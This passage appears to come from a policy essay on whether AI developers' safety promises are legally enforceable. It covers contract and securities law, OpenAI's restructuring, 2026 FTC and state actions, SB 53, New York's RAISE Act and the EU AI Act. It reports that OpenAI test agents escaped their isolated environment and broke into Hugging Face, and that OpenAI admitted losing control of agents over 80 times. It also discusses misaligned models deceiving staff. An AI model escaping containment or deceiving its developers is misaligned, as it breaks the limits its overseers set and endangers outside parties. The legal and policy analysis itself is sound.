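Courts sometimes enforce a firm's public promise as a contract. In the 1890s an English company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its "carbolic smoke ball" as directed, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was sincere. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza and sued, and in 1892 the Court of Appeal held that the company owed her the money. The advertisement specified what readers had to do and what they would receive, whereas a pledge to develop AI safely specifies neither.

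People who would benefit from a promise often cannot enforce it. Wal-Mart had a code of conduct that set labour standards for its suppliers. Workers at supplier factories in China, Bangladesh and several other countries sued, arguing that Wal-Mart had promised to monitor their employers. A US federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2009 because Wal-Mart had only reserved the right to inspect the factories and had not promised the workers that it would.

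American courts can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The company must have made a clear promise that it should have expected someone to rely on. That person must have relied on it, and enforcement must be the only way to avoid injustice. The doctrine is close to Scanlon's view that promises bind because of the assurance they give.

An engineer might try this argument if she turned down a better-paid job because a company's recruiter told her that its pause commitment was binding. The company would reply that its published policy described how it could change the commitment, so she should not have relied on what the recruiter said. Even if she won, the court would probably award her money rather than order a pause.

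#### Commitments that bind until publicly withdrawn

The legal scholar Patrick Leyens, in *Being Held to One's Given Word*, asks how voluntary codes of conduct affect legal duties. He borrows an image from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. A professional who hangs a shingle, or sign, above the office door must be ready to meet the expectations that it creates. Leyens distinguishes four effects that a commitment can have:

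| Effect | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The international ski federation's rules for skiers | Nothing new, because courts treat the rules as describing duties that already exist |
| Static duty | A contract to manufacture to a technical standard | The standard as agreed at the time, unless the contract provides for updates |
| Dynamic duty | Membership of a professional association with a charter | The association's current best practice, until the member leaves |
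| Revocable commitment | A listed company's statement that it will follow a corporate governance code | Compliance, until the company publishes a statement that it will stop complying |

A safety framework most resembles a revocable commitment. Hobbes's objection to rules that their author can repeal applies to it, but such a commitment does bind a company until the company publicly revokes it. If a developer ships an untested model on Monday and announces on Tuesday that it has dropped its testing rule, the rule still bound it on Monday. By the same reasoning, Anthropic did not breach its pause commitment when it published a new policy before the old one required it to pause.

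Leyens's example depends on a law that mostly did not apply to AI developers when they wrote their first frameworks. The European Union requires listed companies to state each year whether they comply with a governance code and, if not, why. Without such a law, anyone suing over the period before the withdrawal still needs a legal ground.

Leyens would let people outside a contract benefit from a company's commitment. The company would not have to prove that it complied, but it would have to give plausible information about the steps it took. This would help outsiders, who rarely know what happened inside the company. Leyens is proposing how courts should treat professional liability, and his view is not settled law.

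### What companies tell investors

Securities law gives investors more power over misleading promises than the general public has. In the United States, Rule 10b-5 lets them sue over a false or misleading statement that was important to people buying or selling shares. They must prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, and that they lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue, without having to show that investors lost money.

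The rules are stricter for the registration statement that a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Investors can sue the company over a material falsehood in that document without proving that the company knew it was false. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes its corporate structure as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence ('AI') safety and responsibility". That description is probably too general for anyone to prove false.

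The filing also contains statements that investors could check. *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed delaying the main training run for its next frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. If the company had invented the delay, investors who lost money could have had a strong legal claim.

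A code of conduct may be harder to enforce than other public promises. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an internal inquiry found that he had broken the company's ethics rules. Shareholders argued that the company had misled them by promoting those rules. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2017, holding that an ethics code is aspirational and does not guarantee that everyone follows it.

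Companies can also protect themselves with warnings. A 1995 law shields many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful cautions. The law does not cover a company's initial public offering, but a similar court-made doctrine can. Anthropic's risk section runs to about 94 pages, according to a Reuters report that Almazora cites.

Securities law also protects investors, who may lose money when a firm keeps a safety promise. Anthropic, for example, warned investors that further pauses could delay its revenue and let competitors get ahead. A bystander harmed by a broken safety promise could not sue under these rules.

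### Charity law and OpenAI

A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose. If it spends them on something else, donors and members of the public usually cannot sue, but the state's attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. This partly solves the problem of who can enforce a promise to the public or agree to change it, since an official can do both.

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so it answered to both states when it reorganised in 2025. It wanted to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation, and it needed the two attorneys general to let the plan proceed. They did so that October on conditions set out in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI made 20 concessions, including these:

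- When directors of the new company decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board oversees how the company develops and releases models, and can halt a release.
- The company publishes an annual report on its progress towards the mission.

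These are still promises by OpenAI, but it made them to public officials in exchange for permission to restructure. If it breaks them, an attorney general can go to court. The first condition will be the hardest to enforce, because it concerns what directors think about. A director who wants to release a model quickly can usually argue that doing so serves the mission.

The Safety and Security Committee has used its power at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had formally asked OpenAI to delay models on two occasions and had met no resistance. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee.

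Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can supervise the company properly. All its members are part-time, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them with oversight. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. OpenAI had agreed that within a year of the restructuring it would appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, but after ten months it had not done so.

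The group also points to an incident that July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June, but advised that the tests did not need to stop. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

When a firm makes its promise to an attorney general, other people also depend on that official's judgment. In EyesOnOpenAI's *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI* (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups argues that the deal did not adequately protect the nonprofit's mission. The coalition could ask California to reconsider the agreement but could not reopen it.

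#### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried, as a donor, to enforce OpenAI's mission in court. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that he put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years. He later accused Sam Altman and Altman's top deputy of turning the organisation towards profit behind his back. The jury considered claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The alleged wrong was misusing charitable assets, which is more specific than breaking a promise to the public.

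OpenAI defeated Musk's suit on 18 May 2026 because he had filed it too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that the statute of limitations barred both claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it.

Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original nonprofit structure. The verdict therefore proves neither that OpenAI kept its promises nor that such promises have no legal force. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though Fortune quotes the judge as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

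The three-year limit is a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. There may not be enough evidence to sue at the first sign of change, and by the time the change is obvious, the deadline may have passed.

### Investigations and lawsuits in 2026

#### The FTC's demands

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It used civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for information. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) describes 50-page demands to each company, covering security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

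Anthropic filed its registration statement that day. Almazora reports that Anthropic disclosed the demand in the statement and listed its subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security.

The FTC can demand documents without accusing anyone, so it may not have settled on a particular wrong. It could look for misleading statements by comparing the marketing materials with what the companies actually did. Its questions about product safety could instead lead to a claim of unfairness, which is a breach of a duty that applies whether or not a company has made a safety promise. A practice is unfair under Section 5 if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

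#### Claims by the states

Several states acted before the FTC confirmed its subpoenas. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the allegation that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while the chatbot gave users dangerous medical advice and helped some plan killings. The claim is mainly about misleading statements. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which would make it harder for an executive to treat penalties as a business expense.

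After the attack on Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI that it "may have violated State and federal law". They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. The letter is about danger and poor control, so it mostly suggests that OpenAI breached duties it would have even if it had promised nothing. The letter was a request, which OpenAI could refuse without disobeying a court.

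California went further and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove fraud under this law, the state only has to show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. The state can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. The law of public nuisance lets officials act against conduct that unreasonably endangers a whole community.

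All three kinds of wrong appear in the state's allegations, though they do different work:

- **Misleading statements.** OpenAI told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. California alleges that it missed or ignored signs that its agents had already escaped, and that it has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
- **Broken promises.** California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". In the complaint's introduction, this helps to explain why OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, and is not a separate ground for punishment.
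- **Breach of an independent duty.** California alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by testing models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. This would be a nuisance even if OpenAI had never said anything about safety.

The nuisance claim weakens the objection that making voluntary promises is a trap, because a developer that makes none can face the same claim. If the policy allegation succeeds, companies will have a reason to follow their internal rules, since a breach can become evidence that their public claims were false. But they might also respond by writing down fewer rules.

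*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct. Such an order could turn some of OpenAI's assurances into legal requirements, as the 2012 order did with Facebook's. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

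#### A suit that takes the companies at their word

That November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' own warnings that AI could cause a catastrophe, rather than with an accusation of false reassurance. The nonprofits comment that "Defendants are not wrong", and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and that a court must stop them. They allege breach of an independent duty here, so the companies' candour about the risks is no defence and supplies some of the evidence.

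Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must show that the practice cost them money or property, as all private parties suing under this law have had to do since 2004. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent its own resources responding to a practice that threatened its existing mission. A person who is only frightened by what the companies are building has no claim under the law.

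## Laws that make AI developers follow their own safety rules

A legislature can order companies to write, publish and obey safety rules, a kind of arrangement the criminologist John Braithwaite called enforced self-regulation. Laws against deception and dangerous conduct apply to a company's safety rules only indirectly. California already applies a version of enforced self-regulation to AI developers, New York will from January 2027, and the European Union has something close to it.

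### Braithwaite's model

Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed the idea as a way to control corporate crime:

1. The government orders each company to write rules that suit its own circumstances.
2. A public agency approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to inspect its operations.
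4. Government inspectors check that this group is independent and tough, for example by counting how many offenders the company has disciplined.
5. The state can punish anyone who breaks the approved rules.

The agency could approve only rules that met minimum standards set by the legislature. For coal mines, the legislature might tell the agency to approve rules that would halve deaths and injuries by a certain year. The head of the compliance group would have to tell the agency whenever managers overruled the group, and failing to do so would be a crime.

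Braithwaite's main reason was that governments cannot afford enough inspectors. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, a forerunner of FINRA, inspected 45% of its members. In 1969 the federal Securities and Exchange Commission inspected only 5.5% of the dealers who did not belong to the association.

Company inspectors can also be more thorough than government inspectors. At an Australian drug factory that Braithwaite visited, a government inspector came for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. The American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. A quality manager told Braithwaite that he secretly gave the laboratory weak samples to see whether the staff would report them. Government inspectors had no legal power to do that.

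All this shows that companies can police themselves, but Braithwaite doubted that they were willing to. He expected a voluntary programme to stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing, but to fail when compliance became expensive. So he wanted the state to punish breaches.

He also thought that rules written for one company could protect people better than uniform ones. A stricter standard is more expensive to meet, so some companies will stop trying and risk the penalty. Past a certain point, making the standard stricter worsens overall performance. That point differs between new and old factories, so an agency could demand more from companies that can comply cheaply.

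Ayres and Braithwaite revised and expanded the proposal in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, placing enforced self-regulation in the middle of a pyramid of strategies. A government would start at the bottom, with voluntary self-regulation, and move up if companies abused its trust, first to enforced self-regulation and then to ordinary rules with penalties. The threat of moving up would give companies a reason to cooperate at the lower levels. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public interest groups to see what the agency sees, so that the agency could not quietly become too friendly with the companies.

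The standard objections are mostly practical. An agency would have to review a different rulebook for every company. Companies know their business better than the agency does, so they can write in loopholes it won't notice. The compliance staff depend on the company for their pay and promotion. Some lawyers also dislike the idea that one company could commit an offence by doing what another may do freely. Braithwaite himself discussed the model's weaknesses at length and recommended it only as part of a mix of strategies.

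The number of rulebooks is a small problem for frontier AI because there are so few developers. The difference in knowledge between developers and regulators is probably a bigger problem, since a developer may be the only party that has tested an unreleased model.

### Whether this is regulation or self-regulation

When the law makes AI developers follow their own safety rules, the arrangement is both self-regulation and regulation, because the company writes the rules and the state makes them binding and punishes breaches. This meets even the critics' legal definition of regulation. Their argument fails at step 2, the premise that the law does not require what a firm imposes on itself.

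A critic could reply that the company is only drafting regulation for the state, as an engineering firm might draft a building code for a city. This is a fair description if the state examines the draft closely and rejects weak rules, but not if it accepts whatever the company writes. People fill in their own tax returns, but the legislature sets the rates. California's AI law instead lets the developers it covers decide how strict their safety rules are, then requires them to publish and follow those rules.

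### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

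A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

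The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters, including:

- the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous;
- the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them;
- the use of outside assessors;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the risks of using models inside the company.

The law requires a developer to "describe" its approach to using outside assessors, for example, but does not specify how often it must use them or where it must set a threshold.

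Developers also have duties that don't depend on what they put in their frameworks. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations.

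A large developer must review its framework every year and may change it at any time. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or accept the justification.

Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that sells a model for 100 days without a promised safeguard may have committed one violation or 100.

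Earlier versions of the bill were tougher. The California State Assembly's analysis records that lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that they also removed a requirement for a yearly independent audit of whether each developer had followed its own rules. The audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. They would have served some of the functions of Braithwaite's compliance group. Without them, the attorney general has to rely largely on what developers publish, what employees report and what investigators can find out.

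### The invented release rule under SB 53

Suppose that the developer in the invented example is a large frontier developer. Its rule is that it will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon until a filter is in place. Whether it breaks SB 53 depends on where it wrote the rule and when it changed it:

| What the developer does | Result under SB 53 |
|---|---|
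| Releases the model without the filter while the rule is in its framework | It has failed to comply with its framework and faces a penalty of up to $1 million |
| Releases the model without the filter and announces that the filter is working | It has also made a false statement, which is a separate violation |
| Removes the rule, releases the model, and publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days | It has complied, provided the new framework still covers the required subjects |
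| Keeps the rule only in a separate voluntary policy, and breaks it | It has not violated its framework, though it may not mislead people about how it manages catastrophic risk |

In the first case, a public authority can punish the developer for breaking a rule the developer wrote, so the rule is regulation in the critics' sense. In the third case, the developer has more freedom than it may seem, because the 30 days appear to start when the developer changes the rule. Outsiders might therefore read about the weaker rule only after the model is on sale.

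### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published a safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this as a precaution. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's hacking tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that the model could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

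The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the High rating required a safeguard OpenAI had not put in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, describes the safeguard as protection against misalignment. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and might deceive staff or sabotage safety research.

#### What the framework required

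OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a table of dangerous abilities, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. For High cybersecurity capability, it requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use within OpenAI, with no other condition.

The column on risks also describes what could happen if a model had High hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Such a model might get past OpenAI's controls and make it harder for the company to manage every other risk.

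OpenAI read the phrase about autonomy as limiting the safeguard as well. In the system card, it called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguard only for models with both abilities. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy but admitted that it had no robust test for this and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

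The Midas Project's reading of the text seems better. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI plans a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity safeguard also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that plan. The same reading appears in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from before the dispute, which noted that cybersecurity was "the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment".

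OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the safeguard is meant to prevent the risk described beside it, and that risk requires autonomy. A court might give this some weight, but a company that left a condition out of its own rule is in a weak position to ask for it later.

The dispute is more about the framework's wording than about the facts. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only retrospectively, and it conceded that this would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". If the framework did require the safeguard, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had met the standard.

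#### How a promise became a legal duty

SB 53 allowed the Midas Project to allege that OpenAI had broken the law. OpenAI also responded in legal terms, telling Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A year earlier, the dispute would have been another argument about a company reinterpreting its promise, like the one over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nobody could have settled it.

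SB 53 makes an exception for false statements about compliance if they were reasonable and the company made them in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to comply. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about the wording, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might reduce the penalty but would not obviously prevent one.

No court has considered the question. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and by early December 2026 it had announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September, but the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) connects the subpoena to the break-in at Hugging Face. California's suit that November alleged unfair competition and public nuisance, and its title page does not cite SB 53.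 When only one official can enforce a rule, breaking it has legal consequences only if that official decides to act.

The Hugging Face attack weakened OpenAI's position on autonomy. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI later announced that it was monitoring its new Astra model for misalignment whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training, and that staff could interrupt it. These measures are much closer to what the Midas Project had asked for, but they do not prove that OpenAI broke its framework in February, because Astra is a more capable model.

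### How a company can lawfully lower its standard

Johnston called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

A developer can also choose which of its plans the law will enforce. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document separate from its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's SB 53. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". SB 53 therefore no longer seems to require OpenAI to keep a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, and the critics could again fairly call such a promise "only a promise".

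According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary safety policy, just before SB 53 took effect. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's findings, considers the framework much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was part of the voluntary policy.

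A company has a good reason to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the one the law enforces. If every ambitious goal in a safety policy could lead to a penalty, the company's lawyers would remove those goals. A separate voluntary policy lets the safety staff aim higher, but the law then enforces only the promises the company was most confident of keeping.

A company can also write flexibility into its rules. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that the 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If the law required a developer to follow a framework with a clause like this, the developer could weaken its safeguards without changing or breaking any rule.

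Some of the reporting duties depend on the company's own definitions too. SB 53 requires a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model, but the developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how in its framework. Gallagher describes a dispute over whether an update required new evaluations. In February 2026 Google released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, while the earlier Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google had promised in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. It first replied that the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on the older model, then added that it had done further safety tests.

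A precise rule would be easier to enforce. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet law, but an attorney general could build a case on numbers like these. Like deception law, SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to write vague rules.

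The policy analyst Dean Ball, whom Gallagher quotes, considers the law's open-endedness arguably a strength. He argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to write good technical standards, and that standards fixed in law in 2025 might already be out of date. He may well be right, but his argument supports letting companies write the rules, not letting them weaken the rules on their own. Under Braithwaite's model, companies also write their own rules, but an agency can refuse a change that makes them too weak.

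A milder check is to require a company that weakens a rule to publish its reasons, so that employees, customers and journalists can read them. This makes quiet changes harder, but the only penalty is whatever harm those readers' disapproval does to the company, as with an ordinary promise.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whatever their own rules allowed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended act closely follows California's text. It drops the ban and requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own frameworks.

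The act still goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

Illinois has tried to add the independent check that California removed. Tech Jacks Solutions' *The Compliance Moat* reports that in May 2026 Illinois became the first state to pass a requirement for independent AI safety audits. Congress could override all these laws. Gallagher notes that in March the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws without proposing a federal requirement that developers have a safety framework.

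#### What signing the EU code changes

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

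The act describes these duties broadly, and a code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company writes a framework that defines in advance which risks it will accept. It sends the framework to the Commission's AI Office, reports on each model, and goes ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, according to CIO Dive. Anthropic and Google also signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

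The AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the code of practice, so it covers Meta, which hasn't signed. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that hasn't signed must show this by other means and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

A signatory that breaks the code has not automatically broken the act, but it loses its easiest way of proving that it complied. The act's duties still apply if it withdraws from the code, so the code is a promise about how to obey a law. By contrast, a company that abandoned the Seoul commitments in 2024 would have had no similar European duty, because the act's rules for these models did not yet apply.

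The act also makes it riskier for a company to lower its own standard. Suppose our developer removes the filter from its European framework. It could follow the new version and still break the act if the Commission finds that it is not doing enough to reduce systemic risk. The Commission can therefore judge the rules themselves as well as whether the company followed them, although nobody has to approve the rules before a release.

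| | Braithwaite's model | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the company's rules | A public agency | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody in advance, but the Commission can find them inadequate |
| What limits a company that wants to weaken them | The agency's approval and legal minimum standards | A duty to publish the change and the reasons | Much the same as SB 53 | A separate duty to reduce systemic risk |
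| Status in December 2026 | Academic proposal | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company campaigned against a stricter bill in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

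The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a gap in SB 53. Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can also count, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Next Web, citing Politico, reports that the break-in did not trigger the law and that OpenAI disclosed it without having to. Lawmakers made such gaps more likely by limiting some kinds of incident to those that caused harm.

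OpenAI asked for a requirement that developers monitor models for signs of serious incidents during training and testing. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

Several people questioned OpenAI's motives for seeking more regulation. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues that expensive rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned the governor that young companies often cannot afford to comply. The danger to small companies is limited for now, because a company with less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to have a framework. Kimura worries that the rules might eventually apply to more companies, but he also thinks the new protections may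 be necessary.

The Next Web collected other reactions. The journalist Pranav Dixit suggested that OpenAI can advertise how good its models are at hacking and then take credit for restraining them. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies cannot complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework in February, found the company's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". But he welcomed the request because many policymakers had not realised that a model can be dangerous before release.

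OpenAI's proposal would fix part of the problem with SB 53. If the legislature wrote the monitoring duty into the law, no developer could remove it by editing its framework. But developers could still choose their own thresholds and lower them. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident was also narrow, covering conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into the company's own systems, and an attack like that would apparently not count.

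## When an industry makes rules for its members

A developer that writes its own safety standard can also lower it. If an industry body writes the rule instead, and can judge and punish the companies that break it, no single developer can drop the rule when it becomes expensive. This is self-regulation in Ogus's legal sense, and it is the form that best withstands the critics' argument.

If an industry body can punish its members only because a statute backs it, critics may still say that the regulation comes from the law and that the industry only administers it.

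### What the state contributes

Black sorts collective self-regulation into four types according to the government's part in it. The examples in this table are not hers:

| Type | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mandated | Requires or designates a group to make and enforce rules, within a framework that the state sets | FINRA, which American brokers must join |
| Sanctioned | Approves the rules that a group has written | FINRA again, because a federal agency approves its rules |
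| Coerced | Threatens to legislate if the industry does not act | An advertising code written to head off a statute |
| Voluntary | Nothing | The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers |

"Sanctioned" here means approved. Mandated and sanctioned schemes can satisfy even the critics' legal definition of regulation if a public authority can punish those who break the rules. A coerced scheme does not meet that definition because the law requires nothing yet, though an industry that acts to avoid a statute is hardly acting freely. A voluntary scheme is the only kind in which all the pressure to comply must come from the industry itself.

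The Australian and British government guides that Black reviewed suggest not using self-regulation for particularly high-risk activities. AI developers warn that their own products could cause catastrophes, so by this advice the developers are poor candidates for voluntary self-regulation.

### Why states delegate, and why capture follows

Ogus explains delegation as a legislature's choice between having a public agency regulate a trade and having a body run by the trade do it. The trade's body is often cheaper. Its staff know the business, so it spends less on working out what the rules should say and whether people are following them. Members may trust colleagues more than officials. The body can usually amend its rules with less formality, and the trade pays for it, whereas taxpayers normally pay for an agency.

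Firms may themselves want standards, because when buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, one bad supplier damages the reputation of the rest. Each firm would still save money by cutting its own quality, so the industry body has a reason to police its members.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. Firms have to lobby to capture a public agency, but they already run an industry body. Ogus quotes the economist John Kay as saying that with self-regulation, "regulatory capture is there from the outset".

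The typical abuse of self-regulation is to keep competitors out. A licensing body can demand more training than the work needs, which makes practitioners scarcer and raises their fees. A profession can ban advertising as undignified, which stops customers from comparing prices. Ogus reviews studies that found strong evidence of inflated earnings among lawyers, dentists, opticians and dry cleaners, although the results for architects and several medical professions were less clear. Governments have little reason to object, because consumers pay the cost through higher prices and it never appears in the public accounts.

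AI developers could capture their own regulator by writing rules too expensive for any newcomer to follow, or too lenient to protect anyone. Ogus's remedy for inflated prices is to make several self-regulatory bodies compete, so that customers can choose the mix of price and standards they prefer. Such competition would do little about lenient safety rules, because the people a dangerous model might harm are often not its customers, and developers could all join the most lenient body.

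### How FINRA works

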